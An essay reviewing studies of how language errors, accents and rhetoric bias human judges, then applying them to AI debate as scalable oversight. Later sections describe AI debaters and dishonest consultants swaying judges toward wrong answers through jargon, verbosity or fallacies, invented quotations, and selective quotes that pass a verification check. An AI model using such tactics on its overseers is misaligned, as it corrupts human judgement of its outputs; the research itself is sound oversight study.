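Teachers show bias if language mistakes lower an essay's marks for something the mistakes don't affect, such as the strength of the argument. A low overall mark for an essay full of mistakes isn't a sign of bias, because teachers usually have to mark language as well as content. Studies going back to the 1920s have found that essays with tidy handwriting and few mechanical errors get higher marks than other essays with the same content.

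In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) tested how spelling affects the assessment of essays by students learning English. In their first study, 51 trainee teachers assessed four real essays that differed in overall quality and in spelling, rating several characteristics of each text separately. Added spelling mistakes lowered the ratings of almost all of these characteristics. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects judgements of others. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the lower ratings, because readers can usually tell which word was meant.

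A teacher's beliefs about the writer can have a similar effect. In *Influence of Social-Class Information and Spelling Mistakes on Judgment of Essays* (1983), researchers asked 244 student teachers to assess an essay with either more or fewer spelling mistakes, and varied the information they gave about the pupil's social class. The student teachers rated the essay lower when it had many mistakes and also when they believed the pupil came from a lower social class, so the same pupil could lose marks for both.

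Both experiments used trainees, and experienced teachers might be better at keeping spelling apart from content. They might also have stronger habits.

### Surveys and review scores

Many researchers say that journals have rejected their papers because of the English. For *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023), Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities in 2021. They estimated that, among researchers who had published only one paper in English, 38 percent of those from countries with moderate English proficiency reported such rejections, compared with 36 percent of those from countries with low proficiency and 14 percent of native speakers. About 43 percent of each non-native group said that reviewers often or always asked them to improve their English, compared with 3 percent of native speakers.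 For an earlier paper, *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* (2020), Ramírez-Castañeda surveyed 49 Colombian biologists, of whom 43.5 percent reported at least one rejection or request for revision because of their grammar.

These figures depend on authors' accounts of why journals rejected their papers. A reviewer who finds the methods weak may also complain about the English, and the author may remember that complaint as the decisive one. A request to correct the English may be justified, and it doesn't mean the reviewer thought less of the research. The survey by Amano and colleagues could also understate the problem, because it left out people who had never published in English as first author and probably missed many who had given up research because of the language.

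Walker, Barros and colleagues (2015), in *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias*, analysed about 9,600 reviews from the publisher Frontiers and about 2,200 from four international computer science conferences. Papers whose first author worked in a non-English-speaking country scored lower in both sets, by 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Reviewers from English-speaking countries were no harsher on these papers than other reviewers.

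The results for individual regions were mixed. First authors from southern Europe scored lower than others at Frontiers and at the international conferences, but higher at three conferences held in Spain. The only clear sign of regional favouritism at the international conferences was that North American reviewers were unusually generous to authors from eastern Asia, but this finding is based on only 31 reviews.

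Walker and colleagues counted a difference as bias only if some kinds of reviewer showed it more than others, so their method can't detect a prejudice that all reviewers share. If all reviewers marked down awkward English equally, the data would look the same as if papers from non-English-speaking countries were weaker.

Comparisons by country can also pick up reviewers' reactions to a paper's topic. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 15,645 reviews of language technology papers for comments that unfairly praised or criticized a paper because of the language it covered. Papers on languages other than English received such comments at a substantially higher rate, and unfair criticism was more common than unfair praise. One reviewer of a paper that was explicitly about Korean asked for tests on Japanese. A native English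 speaker who wrote flawlessly about Korean could get the same comment, so this bias is separate from bias against awkward prose. But researchers in Korea are presumably more likely to study Korean, so comparing their review scores with those of American researchers could mix up the two biases.

### Accents and belief

Experiments with speech can vary a speaker's accent while keeping every word the same. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) describes the best-known one, by Lev-Ari and Keysar in 2010. Native English speakers heard 45 little-known claims, such as "Ants don't sleep", in a native, mild or heavy accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar told them that the speakers were only reciting statements a native speaker had written, so an accent gave no reason to doubt the author's knowledge. The listeners still judged the claims less true when a non-native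 speaker said them. Lev-Ari and Keysar explained this by the fluency account, since accented speech is harder to process.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found the effect again with Polish-accented English, and it was smaller among people who had listened to the accent beforehand. Souza and Markman used the original statements with Brazilian and Korean speakers and found no effect. They also found that adding background noise to statements did not change how true people thought they were. Stocker found no effect of accent in Switzerland either.

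Lorenzoni and colleagues recorded 80 little-known facts in Italian, using 20 native speakers and 20 speakers from 16 other countries. Each of 60 Italian participants heard either native or foreign speakers. They listened to half of the statements once, did some arithmetic, and then judged the truth of all 80. Repetition made statements seem truer, as usual, and the effect was about the same for native and foreign speakers. The researchers had expected a smaller effect for foreign speakers if their accents made the statements harder to process.

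A separate group of Italians rated the foreign speakers' voices less favourably on traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness. These attitudes didn't carry over into judgements of whether the statements were true. People can apparently be prejudiced against a speaker without doubting what the speaker says, at least when the speaker is reading out trivia.

The experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect. Its design may also explain part of the difference from Lev-Ari and Keysar's result. Their participants heard native and foreign speakers mixed together, which makes differences in how easy the speakers are to understand more noticeable and may bring stereotypes to mind.

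### Three reasons for a lower rating

A reader could give an awkward argument less credit for at least three reasons:

1. **Effort.** The text takes more work to read, and the reader mistakes the difficulty for a fault in the argument.
2. **Identity.** The wording suggests that the author is foreign, and the reader thinks less of foreign authors' work.
3. **Obscured content.** The errors hide what the author means, so the reader never sees the point or can't tell which of two claims the author is making.

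Effort, identity and comprehension could all affect how a judge treats the clumsy bus objection. The judge might tire of the long sentence, assume the critic is a foreigner with less expertise, or not realize that the objection is about summer travel. Only the first two are clearly biases, since a judge has no reason to accept an objection they can't understand.

Most of the experiments can't separate these causes. The table sets out which of them could have produced each result.

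| Change | Result | Effort | Identity | Obscured content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional editing of economics papers | Higher ratings | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Non-standard English in abstracts | Lower ratings, inconclusive | Possible | Possible | Unlikely but untested |
| Spelling mistakes in learners' essays | Lower ratings of most qualities | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Telling teachers a pupil's social class | Lower judgements for lower-class pupils | No | Yes (class, not nationality) | No |
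| Noise added to spoken statements | No difference in belief | Tested, not found | No | No clear sign |

Judgements about where the students came from are unlikely to explain the spelling result, because the teachers were already marking essays by learners of English. The mistakes might still have made them think a particular student was careless or weak.

Hiding authors' names leaves the prose unchanged, so it can test whether reviewers are responding to who wrote a paper. Reguera describes a large randomized trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*, in which reviewers and editors favoured authors they took to be native or near-native speakers of English. Hiding the authors' identities evened out the ratings, so most of the disadvantage there seems to have come from knowing who the authors were. Walker and colleagues cite a similar study of submissions to an American Heart Association meeting,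 in which anonymous review narrowed the gap between authors from English-speaking countries and others.

Hiding authors' names doesn't always remove the gap. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analysed 76,453 reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that hides authors' names from reviewers. Papers with more authors from countries where English is less widely spoken got lower ratings, and less praise and more criticism for their clarity. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for what each reviewer wrote about other matters, such as accuracy and novelty. The papers could have been weaker in ways the analysis missed, and some reviewers may have recognized authors from papers already posted online.

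Reviewers can also guess an author's background from the prose. Lepp and Smith interviewed 14 people who had taken part in the conference, 13 of them non-native English speakers. Several described treating mistakes with plurals or tenses as a sign of a non-native author, and that in turn as a sign of weaker research. One thought reviewers would blame haste for typos in a paper from Princeton, but poor English for the same typos in a paper from a non-English-speaking country. Another questioned the rest of the work if the authors hadn't bothered to run a grammar checker. This last concern is about care, so it could apply to native speakers too.

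There is less evidence on whether awkward English obscures content, because few of these studies checked what readers had understood. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues recommend that future studies do so. Feld and colleagues cite an experiment in which undergraduates understood scientific abstracts better when the writing had been improved. Reviewers' own reports of how readable a text is can be unreliable. Reguera, an editor of *Applied and Environmental Microbiology*, quotes one comment that a manuscript submitted to the journal was "basically unreadable" and another that its text was understandable in most cases. She doubts that the paper was unreadable, since reviewers had seen the value of its science.

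The mix of causes affects how far this evidence applies to AI oversight. Any penalty for seeming foreign should be much weaker when overseers know that an AI system wrote the text, though they could still take clumsy wording as a sign of a less capable model. The effort of reading awkward prose and the content it obscures should matter about as much as they do with a human author, and the editing experiment suggests that their combined effect on a hurried expert is small but not negligible. When people write the arguments, as in some debate experiments or outside criticism of a company's safety report, all three causes could apply.

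### What AI polishing has changed

Authors can now have a language model correct their English at little or no cost. Lepp and Smith cite an estimate that, by January 2024, ChatGPT had substantially altered about 17.5 percent of the sentences in new computer science papers posted online. The share had risen faster in papers whose first authors were in China and continental Europe than in papers whose first authors were in the United States and Britain.

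Lepp and Smith compared reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If reviewers had been reacting only to grammar, the gap in their ratings should have shrunk a good deal after the release. The differences in ratings, praise and criticism mostly shrank, but for most groups the change was too small to rule out chance. The exception was authors at Chinese institutions, whose papers reviewers no longer rated more harshly than other papers.

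The comparison can't show what effect ChatGPT had, because the researchers didn't know which authors had used it, and the number of authors from Asia was also growing quickly. An author's institution is also only a rough guide to their first language. But the interviews suggest one reason why cleaner grammar helped less than Lepp and Smith had expected. Some reviewers had started to treat a ChatGPT-like style, with flowery language and words such as "delve", as a new sign of a non-native author. One said "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" when she realized she had described both getting a poor impression from this style and distrusting papers with grammar mistakes.

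Authors knew about this and tried to remove wording that might give them away. That takes skill in English, so those who most need a model's help may be the least able to disguise it. They may also miss changes the model makes to their meaning. In the economics experiment, the students checked every edited paper and answered the editors' questions, but an author who accepts a model's corrections the night before a deadline may do neither. Non-native speakers who don't use AI can also face suspicion because, as Reguera points out, AI-text detectors may wrongly flag their work.

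Readers can now infer less about an author from polished prose. Correct, fluent English once suggested that a paper's authors had training, careful colleagues or money for an editor, any of which might go along with better research. An author without any of these can now produce the same sentences, as in the earlier example where every writer can write clearly. Lepp and Smith didn't measure the quality of the research, so we can't tell from their study how useful a signal good prose used to be or how much less useful it is now.

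Awkward prose has also become harder to interpret. One reviewer might assume that anyone who cared would have used a free tool to fix the mistakes, and so judge them more severely than before. Another might take the same mistakes as a sign that the authors wrote the paper themselves. The interviews hint at the first reaction but can't show how common either is.

Some reviewers already look for other signals. One told Lepp and Smith that AI writing tends to keep repeating an idea, whereas concise, accurate prose with some jargon suggested an expert or a native speaker. The interviews took place between November 2023 and August 2024, and a model can write concisely and use jargon if asked, so this signal may not last either.

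## Rhetorical style in AI debates with human judges

Reviewers usually read a paper without seeing a rebuttal. In a debate, an opponent answers each argument, and a good answer might cancel any advantage the argument gained from its style. Liu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 369 people, who each judged one written debate between two AI systems. They changed the rhetoric on one side and measured how often people chose that side.

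### Rewriting one side of a mystery

The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. One AI system accused the real culprit, a guest named Fiona Duncan, and the other accused an innocent guest, Colonel Barrow. The judges never saw the story, so they depended on the two systems for the facts.

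Each side has three turns. In the first, it tells the story using true facts that suit its case, without accusing anyone. In the second, it makes its accusation, and in the third, it rebuts the other side's. Neither side may invent evidence, but Fiona's accuser can mention that her pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the colonel's accuser can mention his large coat pockets. A whole debate is about 610 to 830 words.

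For each story, Liu and colleagues had a language model write one plain debate. They then made 16 altered versions of it by rewriting one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- Anchoring: the side keeps returning to one fact from its opening and weighs all later evidence against it.
- Fallacies: the side uses flawed reasoning, such as insisting that there are only two possible explanations when there are more.
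- Jargon: the side describes ordinary facts in technical or legal terms. In the example that Liu and colleagues gave the model, a delay becomes "a downstream scheduling variance caused by two upstream task overruns".
- Verbosity: the side adds another reason for its conclusion, with its own facts and explanation.

Each style appears in two versions on each side of each story. With the four plain debates, that makes 68.

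Liu and colleagues recruited 400 fluent English speakers online across 35 countries and later excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each judge did a practice round, then read one debate turn by turn and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. Judges earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they chose correctly.

### How far the verdicts moved

Judges of the altered debates chose the side with the added rhetoric 58.6 percent of the time. The two sides received it equally often, so the figure would have been about 50 percent if the rhetoric had made no difference. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate that it shifted judges' choices towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The table gives this estimate and a separate one for each style.

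| Style | Shift towards the rewritten side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who later named the rewritten side as more biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| All four | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 30% |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people judged debates in each style. The differences between the styles could also easily be due to chance. The data support the claim that rhetoric of these kinds affects verdicts, but they don't show that verbosity has a larger effect than jargon, or that jargon has any effect by itself.

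The pooled figure also obscures an odd difference between the first and second speakers. In the plain debates, 70.8 percent of judges chose the side that spoke first. That share was 66.9 percent when the first speaker used the rhetoric and 49.7 percent when the second speaker did. Rhetoric apparently didn't help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's share by 21 points. The average of those two effects is 8.6 points, but the statistical model behind the estimate assumes that rhetoric helps both sides about equally. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the imbalance may be partly due to chance.

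Judges weren't good at finding the culprit. About 51 percent were right, whether the debate was plain or altered. Liu and colleagues had added rhetoric to the correct side as often as to the wrong one, so it didn't lower the judges' average accuracy.

People who are close to guessing are also easier to sway. In the model that Liu and colleagues used, a push that raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 59 percent would raise a 90 percent chance only to 93 percent. The shift could be much smaller on questions where the evidence clearly favours one side. It could also vary between stories more than the interval suggests, because the calculation treats the 369 judges as independent although they all judged debates about the same four mysteries.

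### Was it the style that moved them?

Only the jargon debates come close to presenting the same substance in different words. The verbose side has more evidence, and a judge can reasonably find two reasons more convincing than one. In the fallacy debates, the rewritten side's reasoning is worse, so a careful judge should have moved away from it. The three estimates other than verbosity average 7.8 points, so the extra evidence doesn't seem to account for the whole shift.

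A bigger complication is that Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each altered debate, and kept it only if at least one model switched to the side with the rhetoric and none switched away from it. They regenerated the debates that failed. One jargon version that passed had switched five of the six models from the culprit to an innocent suspect. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and a model simply told to use jargon might have less effect on people.

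This selection could also have favoured arguments that were better for reasons unrelated to their style. A rewrite that happened to explain the heel marks unusually well could pass the test as easily as one with impressive terminology, and the plain debates never had to pass it. To separate the effect of style from that of selection, researchers could regenerate one side of each plain debate in the same plain style, keep the versions that changed an AI judge's verdict, and measure how much those versions swayed human judges.

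Selection makes the experiment more relevant in one way, because a debater trained to win would also keep using whatever persuaded its judge. However, Liu and colleagues didn't study whether training produces rhetoric like this.

Their debates only partly test whether an opponent's reply can counter rhetoric. They rewrote one side and left the other side's turns as they were in the plain debate. The opponent could therefore rebut the basic accusation, but it couldn't point out that the jargon added nothing or that there was a third explanation, and it couldn't answer the extra reason in the verbose version. A fixed reply evidently doesn't cancel the advantage, but an opponent that had read the rhetoric might do better.

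The experiment also never had both debaters use the rhetoric, so it can't show whether the advantages would cancel out if both learned to use it.

Liu and colleagues didn't test plainer, more quotable or non-native wording. They had a language model score each side's debating out of 30, partly for clear and fluent writing, and rejected any debate in which a side scored below 27. An argument written like the clumsy bus objection would probably have failed. The results are relevant to readability only because jargon and extra length usually make an argument harder or slower to read. Neither appeared to reduce a side's votes, which fits raters' preference for long answers better than it fits the idea that judges favour whatever is easiest to read.

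### Speaking order

Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75 versus 32 percent. Speaking order is unrelated to the substance of either case, so this would be a large presentation effect.

However, Liu and colleagues never ran the same story in both orders. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the effect of speaking order can't be separated from differences between the stories. The table compares the judges' results with votes from a website where readers of the full stories say who they think is guilty. The last column covers only the judges who explained their verdicts.

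| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Readers who blamed the culprit | Readers who blamed the innocent suspect | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 1,463 | 289 | 72% |
| Stolen trophy | Second | 1,161 | 190 | 51% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 1,040 | 913 | 66% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 830 | 594 | 29% |

The readers' votes suggest that the quarterback and trophy mysteries are fairly easy and the necklace and briefcase mysteries are harder. Within each pair, judges did much better on the story in which the debater accusing the culprit spoke first. This makes it more plausible that speaking first helps, but other differences between the four stories could still explain the results.

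Evidence from an AI judge suggests the opposite order effect. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues found that taking turns could bias the judge, a language model, towards the second speaker, so in their later debates they had both sides write at the same time. The second speaker in the 2025 study could read and answer what the first had just written, whereas Liu and colleagues wrote each side's accusation without reference to the other's. The direction of an order effect may therefore depend on the rules of the debate as well as on who is judging.

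### What judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about biased debating, which Liu and colleagues defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55 percent said they had noticed biased debating, compared with 49 percent of those who had read a plain debate, so noticing it was a weak indicator of whether a debate contained any of the added rhetoric. Only 30 percent picked out the rewritten side, and 11 percent identified the style.

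Judges who correctly identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Recognizing the rhetoric may have led them to discount it. But they identified the side after giving their verdicts, and people who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

They were also no more accurate than the other judges (52 versus 51 percent). We should expect this if they did discount the rhetoric, because the rhetoric was on the correct side half of the time. Ignoring a bad style improves accuracy only if the style is more common on the wrong side, or if the judge can still assess the argument itself.

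Experience did not clearly protect judges from being swayed by style. Judges who said they were familiar with the style they had read were as likely as other judges to side with it, and those with more experience of judging debates were no more accurate. More confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the rewritten side.

Liu and colleagues also sorted 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. The researchers suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help, though they warn that the reasons judges gave varied from story to story.

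The suggestion looks weaker when the stories are considered separately. Of the 56 judges who relied on physical evidence, 53 had read about the quarterback or the necklace, the two stories that judges found easiest. In the quarterback story, those who relied on it did slightly worse than the others (63 against 76 percent). In the necklace story they did far better (85 against 25 percent), but the main physical clue there was the dents from Fiona's heels, so a judge who cited it had usually accepted the correct side's best argument. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help only when that evidence supports the correct side.

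Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the rhetoric either. In the altered debates, 31 of the 45 judges who cited physical evidence chose the rewritten side. In the necklace debate, one judge found the verbose, incorrect case against the colonel more persuasive because it mentioned his baggy suit and large pockets.

### Debates that made people more accurate

Other experiments have found that debate improves human judgement. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country had funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. People chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5,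 and chose again.

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 41.3 percent were right beforehand and 57.6 percent afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy did not clearly change (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than among the people who read debates.

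The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. With only 92 judges, the 95 percent interval around their final accuracy runs from about 47 to 68 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The pattern of changed answers is better evidence that the debates helped. Among people who started out wrong, 19 of 54 switched to the true statement after the debate, but only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the false one. People who were guessing again would have changed right answers about as often as wrong ones. That is roughly what happened with the consultant, where 16 of 39 wrong answers and 18 of 41 right answers changed.

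In an earlier study with similar results, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancy sessions. Unlike the judges in the detective debates, these judges could question the AI systems.

A single advocate did the most harm when it argued for a wrong answer and the judge had started out right. Rahman and colleagues found that only 49.3 percent of judges in those sessions kept the right answer. Far fewer judges abandoned a correct view when an opponent argued the other side, at least among those who started with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19.

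These results are compatible with the shift that Liu and colleagues measured, because in both experiments the same model argued both sides under the same instructions, so neither side is likely to have had a consistent advantage in style. Carro and colleagues also limited each turn to 100 words and presented the two sides in both orders, so neither side could gain much from length or order. The debaters in the COVID-19 study relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to empathy. The experiments show that people can benefit from a debate between similar writers, but they didn't test what happens when one side's rhetoric differs, as it did in the detective debates.

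### When a shift in verdicts lowers accuracy

A debate can make judges more accurate on average even when its style influences their verdicts. Suppose judges are right 41.3 percent of the time before a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Suppose also that one side in every debate uses rhetoric that wins it another 8.6 percent of the verdicts. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 debates.

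| Who uses the rhetoric | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 576 | 57.6% |
| Always the wrong side | 490 | 49.0% |
| The correct side in 500 debates and the wrong side in 500 | 331 + 245 = 576 | 57.6% |

If the wrong side uses the rhetoric in every debate, it wins 86 verdicts that would otherwise have been correct. Judges are still 7.7 points more accurate than before the debate. A researcher who compared only accuracy before and after would correctly report that debate helped, but would miss that rhetoric had removed more than half of the benefit.

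If each side uses the rhetoric equally often, it adds 43 correct verdicts in the half of the debates where the correct side uses it and removes 43 in the other half. Average accuracy therefore stays at 57.6 percent, which hides the influence of style. But a debater that uses the rhetoric wins 86 more debates in 1,000 than it would without it. A developer who used the verdicts as rewards would reward rhetoric in both cases, even though accuracy falls in only one.

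Between these extremes, accuracy depends on w, the share of debates in which the wrong side has the rhetoric:

accuracy = 57.6 + 8.6 × (1 − 2w)

If the wrong side has it in three debates out of four, for example, accuracy is 53.3 percent.

Rhetoric could more easily cancel the smaller benefit of debate in the COVID-19 study, where accuracy rose by only 6.9 points, from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. An 8.6-point shift that always favoured the wrong side would leave judges at 61.5 percent, lower than if they had not read the debate. The benefit would disappear at w = 0.9, when the wrong side has the rhetoric in nine debates out of ten. The 8.6-point figure comes from debates in which people were close to guessing, so it probably overstates the shift for judges who know something about the subject.

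Which side the shift favours also affects whether a developer can correct for it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) distinguishes systematic error in human judgements from random noise, which a method can average out by collecting enough judgements. Running several new debates on the same question should average out much of the effect of rhetoric if both sides are equally likely to use it, but will repeat the same error if the wrong side is always the one using it.

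## When quotations decide an AI debate

Judges of the detective debates couldn't check either side's facts. In other experiments, a program checks the passages that debaters quote from a story. The judge can't read the story, so a point that is easy to quote has an advantage.

### How a debater proves that a line exists

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly old science fiction stories. Researchers choose questions that people answer correctly after reading the whole story but usually get wrong after skimming it for 45 seconds. They keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater. Judges can't rely on general knowledge because the stories are fiction. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still used this design.

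Khan and colleagues had their debaters mark every quotation with a tag. A program then searched the story for the same words in the same order, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It showed the judge the quotation labelled as verified if it found a match, and as unverified if even one word differed. Radhakrishnan had described a similar check in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Both projects told judges to trust only verified quotations, though Khan and colleagues' AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

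The program checks only that the words are in the source. Suppose the bus report contained the sentence "It would be wrong to conclude that the fare cut had no effect on ridership." A debater could quote just "the fare cut had no effect on ridership," and the program would mark the quotation as verified. The judge would learn the truth only if the opponent quoted the rest of the sentence.

### From no benefit to 88 percent

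The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that excerpts from a story helped judges answer questions about it, but adding arguments to the excerpts didn't help further. Writers read the story, argued for one answer in up to 500 characters and attached one to three excerpts. The 194 judges could open the story too, but had only 90 seconds. On about half of the questions, they were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the excerpts added, and 71.7 percent with both excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions.

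The arguments might have failed because nobody answered them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) tested this by adding written counter-arguments and giving 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. Under the original payment scheme, these judges were right 72.2 percent of the time after reading the counter-arguments, compared with 74.8 percent for judgements made with only the story and excerpts. The difference was not statistically significant.

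Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge, who could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team, and each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies (p = 0.04), although an average debate revealed only 3.5 percent of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage (78 percent against 80 for consultancy). GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters.

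About three months later, Khan and colleagues reported a benefit from AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and the researchers used the one an AI judge rated most persuasive. After three rounds, human judges were right in 88 percent of debates, compared with 78 percent of consultancies and 60 percent of cases where they saw only the question and the two answers. The 60 percent comes from a separate set of questions, so the 28-point gain over no help is approximate.

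Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked better than Parrish and colleagues' because they had no fixed length, the judge could ask questions, and the story was hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues' results weaken the first two explanations, since their debates had a fixed length and their judges were equally accurate with and without the chance to ask questions. Hiding the story seems the most likely remaining reason, because judges who can look something up need a debater less.

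The results also conflict less than they seem to. Parrish et al. compared excerpts plus arguments with excerpts alone. Michael et al. and Khan et al. compared debate with consultancy or with no help, so their human results can't show how much of the benefit came from the arguments rather than the quotations.

### Quotations with and without argument

Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately with an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo. It was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Their explanation is that free argument helps the wrong side more, because it makes lying easier. A debater who can only quote has to rely on a text that usually gives more support to the right answer.

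The researchers still kept the arguments in their main experiments, because a list of bare quotations is unnatural for people to read. The arguments made the debate readable but also made the verdicts worse, at least for this AI judge. Human judges might depend more on the arguments' explanations, since a quotation from the middle of a story they don't know can be baffling.

Judges seem to value the quotations. Of the 16 judges in Khan and colleagues' study who answered a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, judges who said they had read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

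But the number of quotations may also sway judges. In the same experiment, each additional excerpt raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 2.8 percentage points when the excerpts appeared alone and by 4.2 points when they came with an argument. The extra excerpts may have contained useful evidence, or judges may have assumed that more excerpts meant a stronger case. The second possibility would be a problem because a debater defending a wrong answer can nearly always find another passage about the same character.

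Khan and colleagues also found that stronger debaters tended to use longer, verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often misquoted the story or invented lines. Unlike a memorable film line, which has to make its point by itself, a quotation in a debate can come with an explanation of who is speaking, and a longer passage leaves less doubt about the context. The comparison doesn't show that long quotations win debates, because the stronger models were probably better at other things too.

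### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues ranked 20 AI debaters by how often they won, then had copies of the same model debate each other. The AI judges were more accurate when the debaters ranked higher, which is evidence against the concern that training debaters to persuade judges would make verdicts worse. The ranking used only judges' votes, not which answers were right, so the side with the right answer must have gained more from the added skill.

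In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer than a right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so they have more room to improve when defending wrong ones. In a debate, an opponent can answer a more persuasive false argument by quoting the passage that contradicts it.

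Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled people. Accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent in debate and fell from 80 to 74 percent in consultancy, but these changes are uncertain because there were only 76 to about 155 sessions of each kind. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that accuracy rose as debaters got stronger, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the two.

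A judge who hears only one side can still be misled by a large amount of verified text, because every quotation can be accurate while the one that matters is missing. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed more of the story per round than debaters did (402 characters compared with 362), but the consultants' judges still did worse. In 52 percent of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

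### Why the right side loses

Both teams read the transcripts of wrongly judged debates and labelled the causes of each error. An error could have several causes, and the two teams used slightly different labels. Judging from the percentages, Michael and colleagues had about 24 wrong verdicts and Khan and colleagues about 57.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
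|---|---|---|
| The correct side used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| The judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| The correct side didn't answer its opponent adequately | 21% | 26% |
| The answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | No such label | 26% |
| The answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | No such label |

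The most common problem was the correct side's use of evidence. Khan and colleagues often found that the debater hadn't quoted a passage in the story that would have clearly proved the right answer or disproved an opponent's claim. Other debaters repeated quotations instead of finding new ones. More capable debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, although their opponents would also improve.

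Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric and style for only about two wrong verdicts. The true number may be higher, because a transcript can't show whether different wording of the same argument would have changed the judge's decision. Testing that would require versions of the argument that differ only in wording.

Twenty-six percent of the errors involved answers that were hard to demonstrate with quotations, which suggests that some true answers are at a disadvantage. This figure doesn't show how large the disadvantage is, because that depends on what share of all debates were about such answers. Khan and colleagues' percentages imply about 490 debates, with about 15 wrong verdicts in this category and 42 in the rest. The table gives the error rates for two possible shares.

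| Share of debates about answers that are hard to quote for | Error rate in those debates | Error rate in the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 10% |
| 25% | 12% | 12% |

Judges were three times as likely to be wrong about these answers if the share was 10 percent, but the answers were at no disadvantage if it was 25 percent. There were also about ten debates on each question, so two or three awkward questions could account for all 15 errors.

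### An answer that no single line states

Michael and colleagues avoided questions that one quotation could settle by keeping only those that careful readers said needed more than a sentence or two of context. The 84 percent accuracy in their study therefore shows that debaters can often make a case from several passages.

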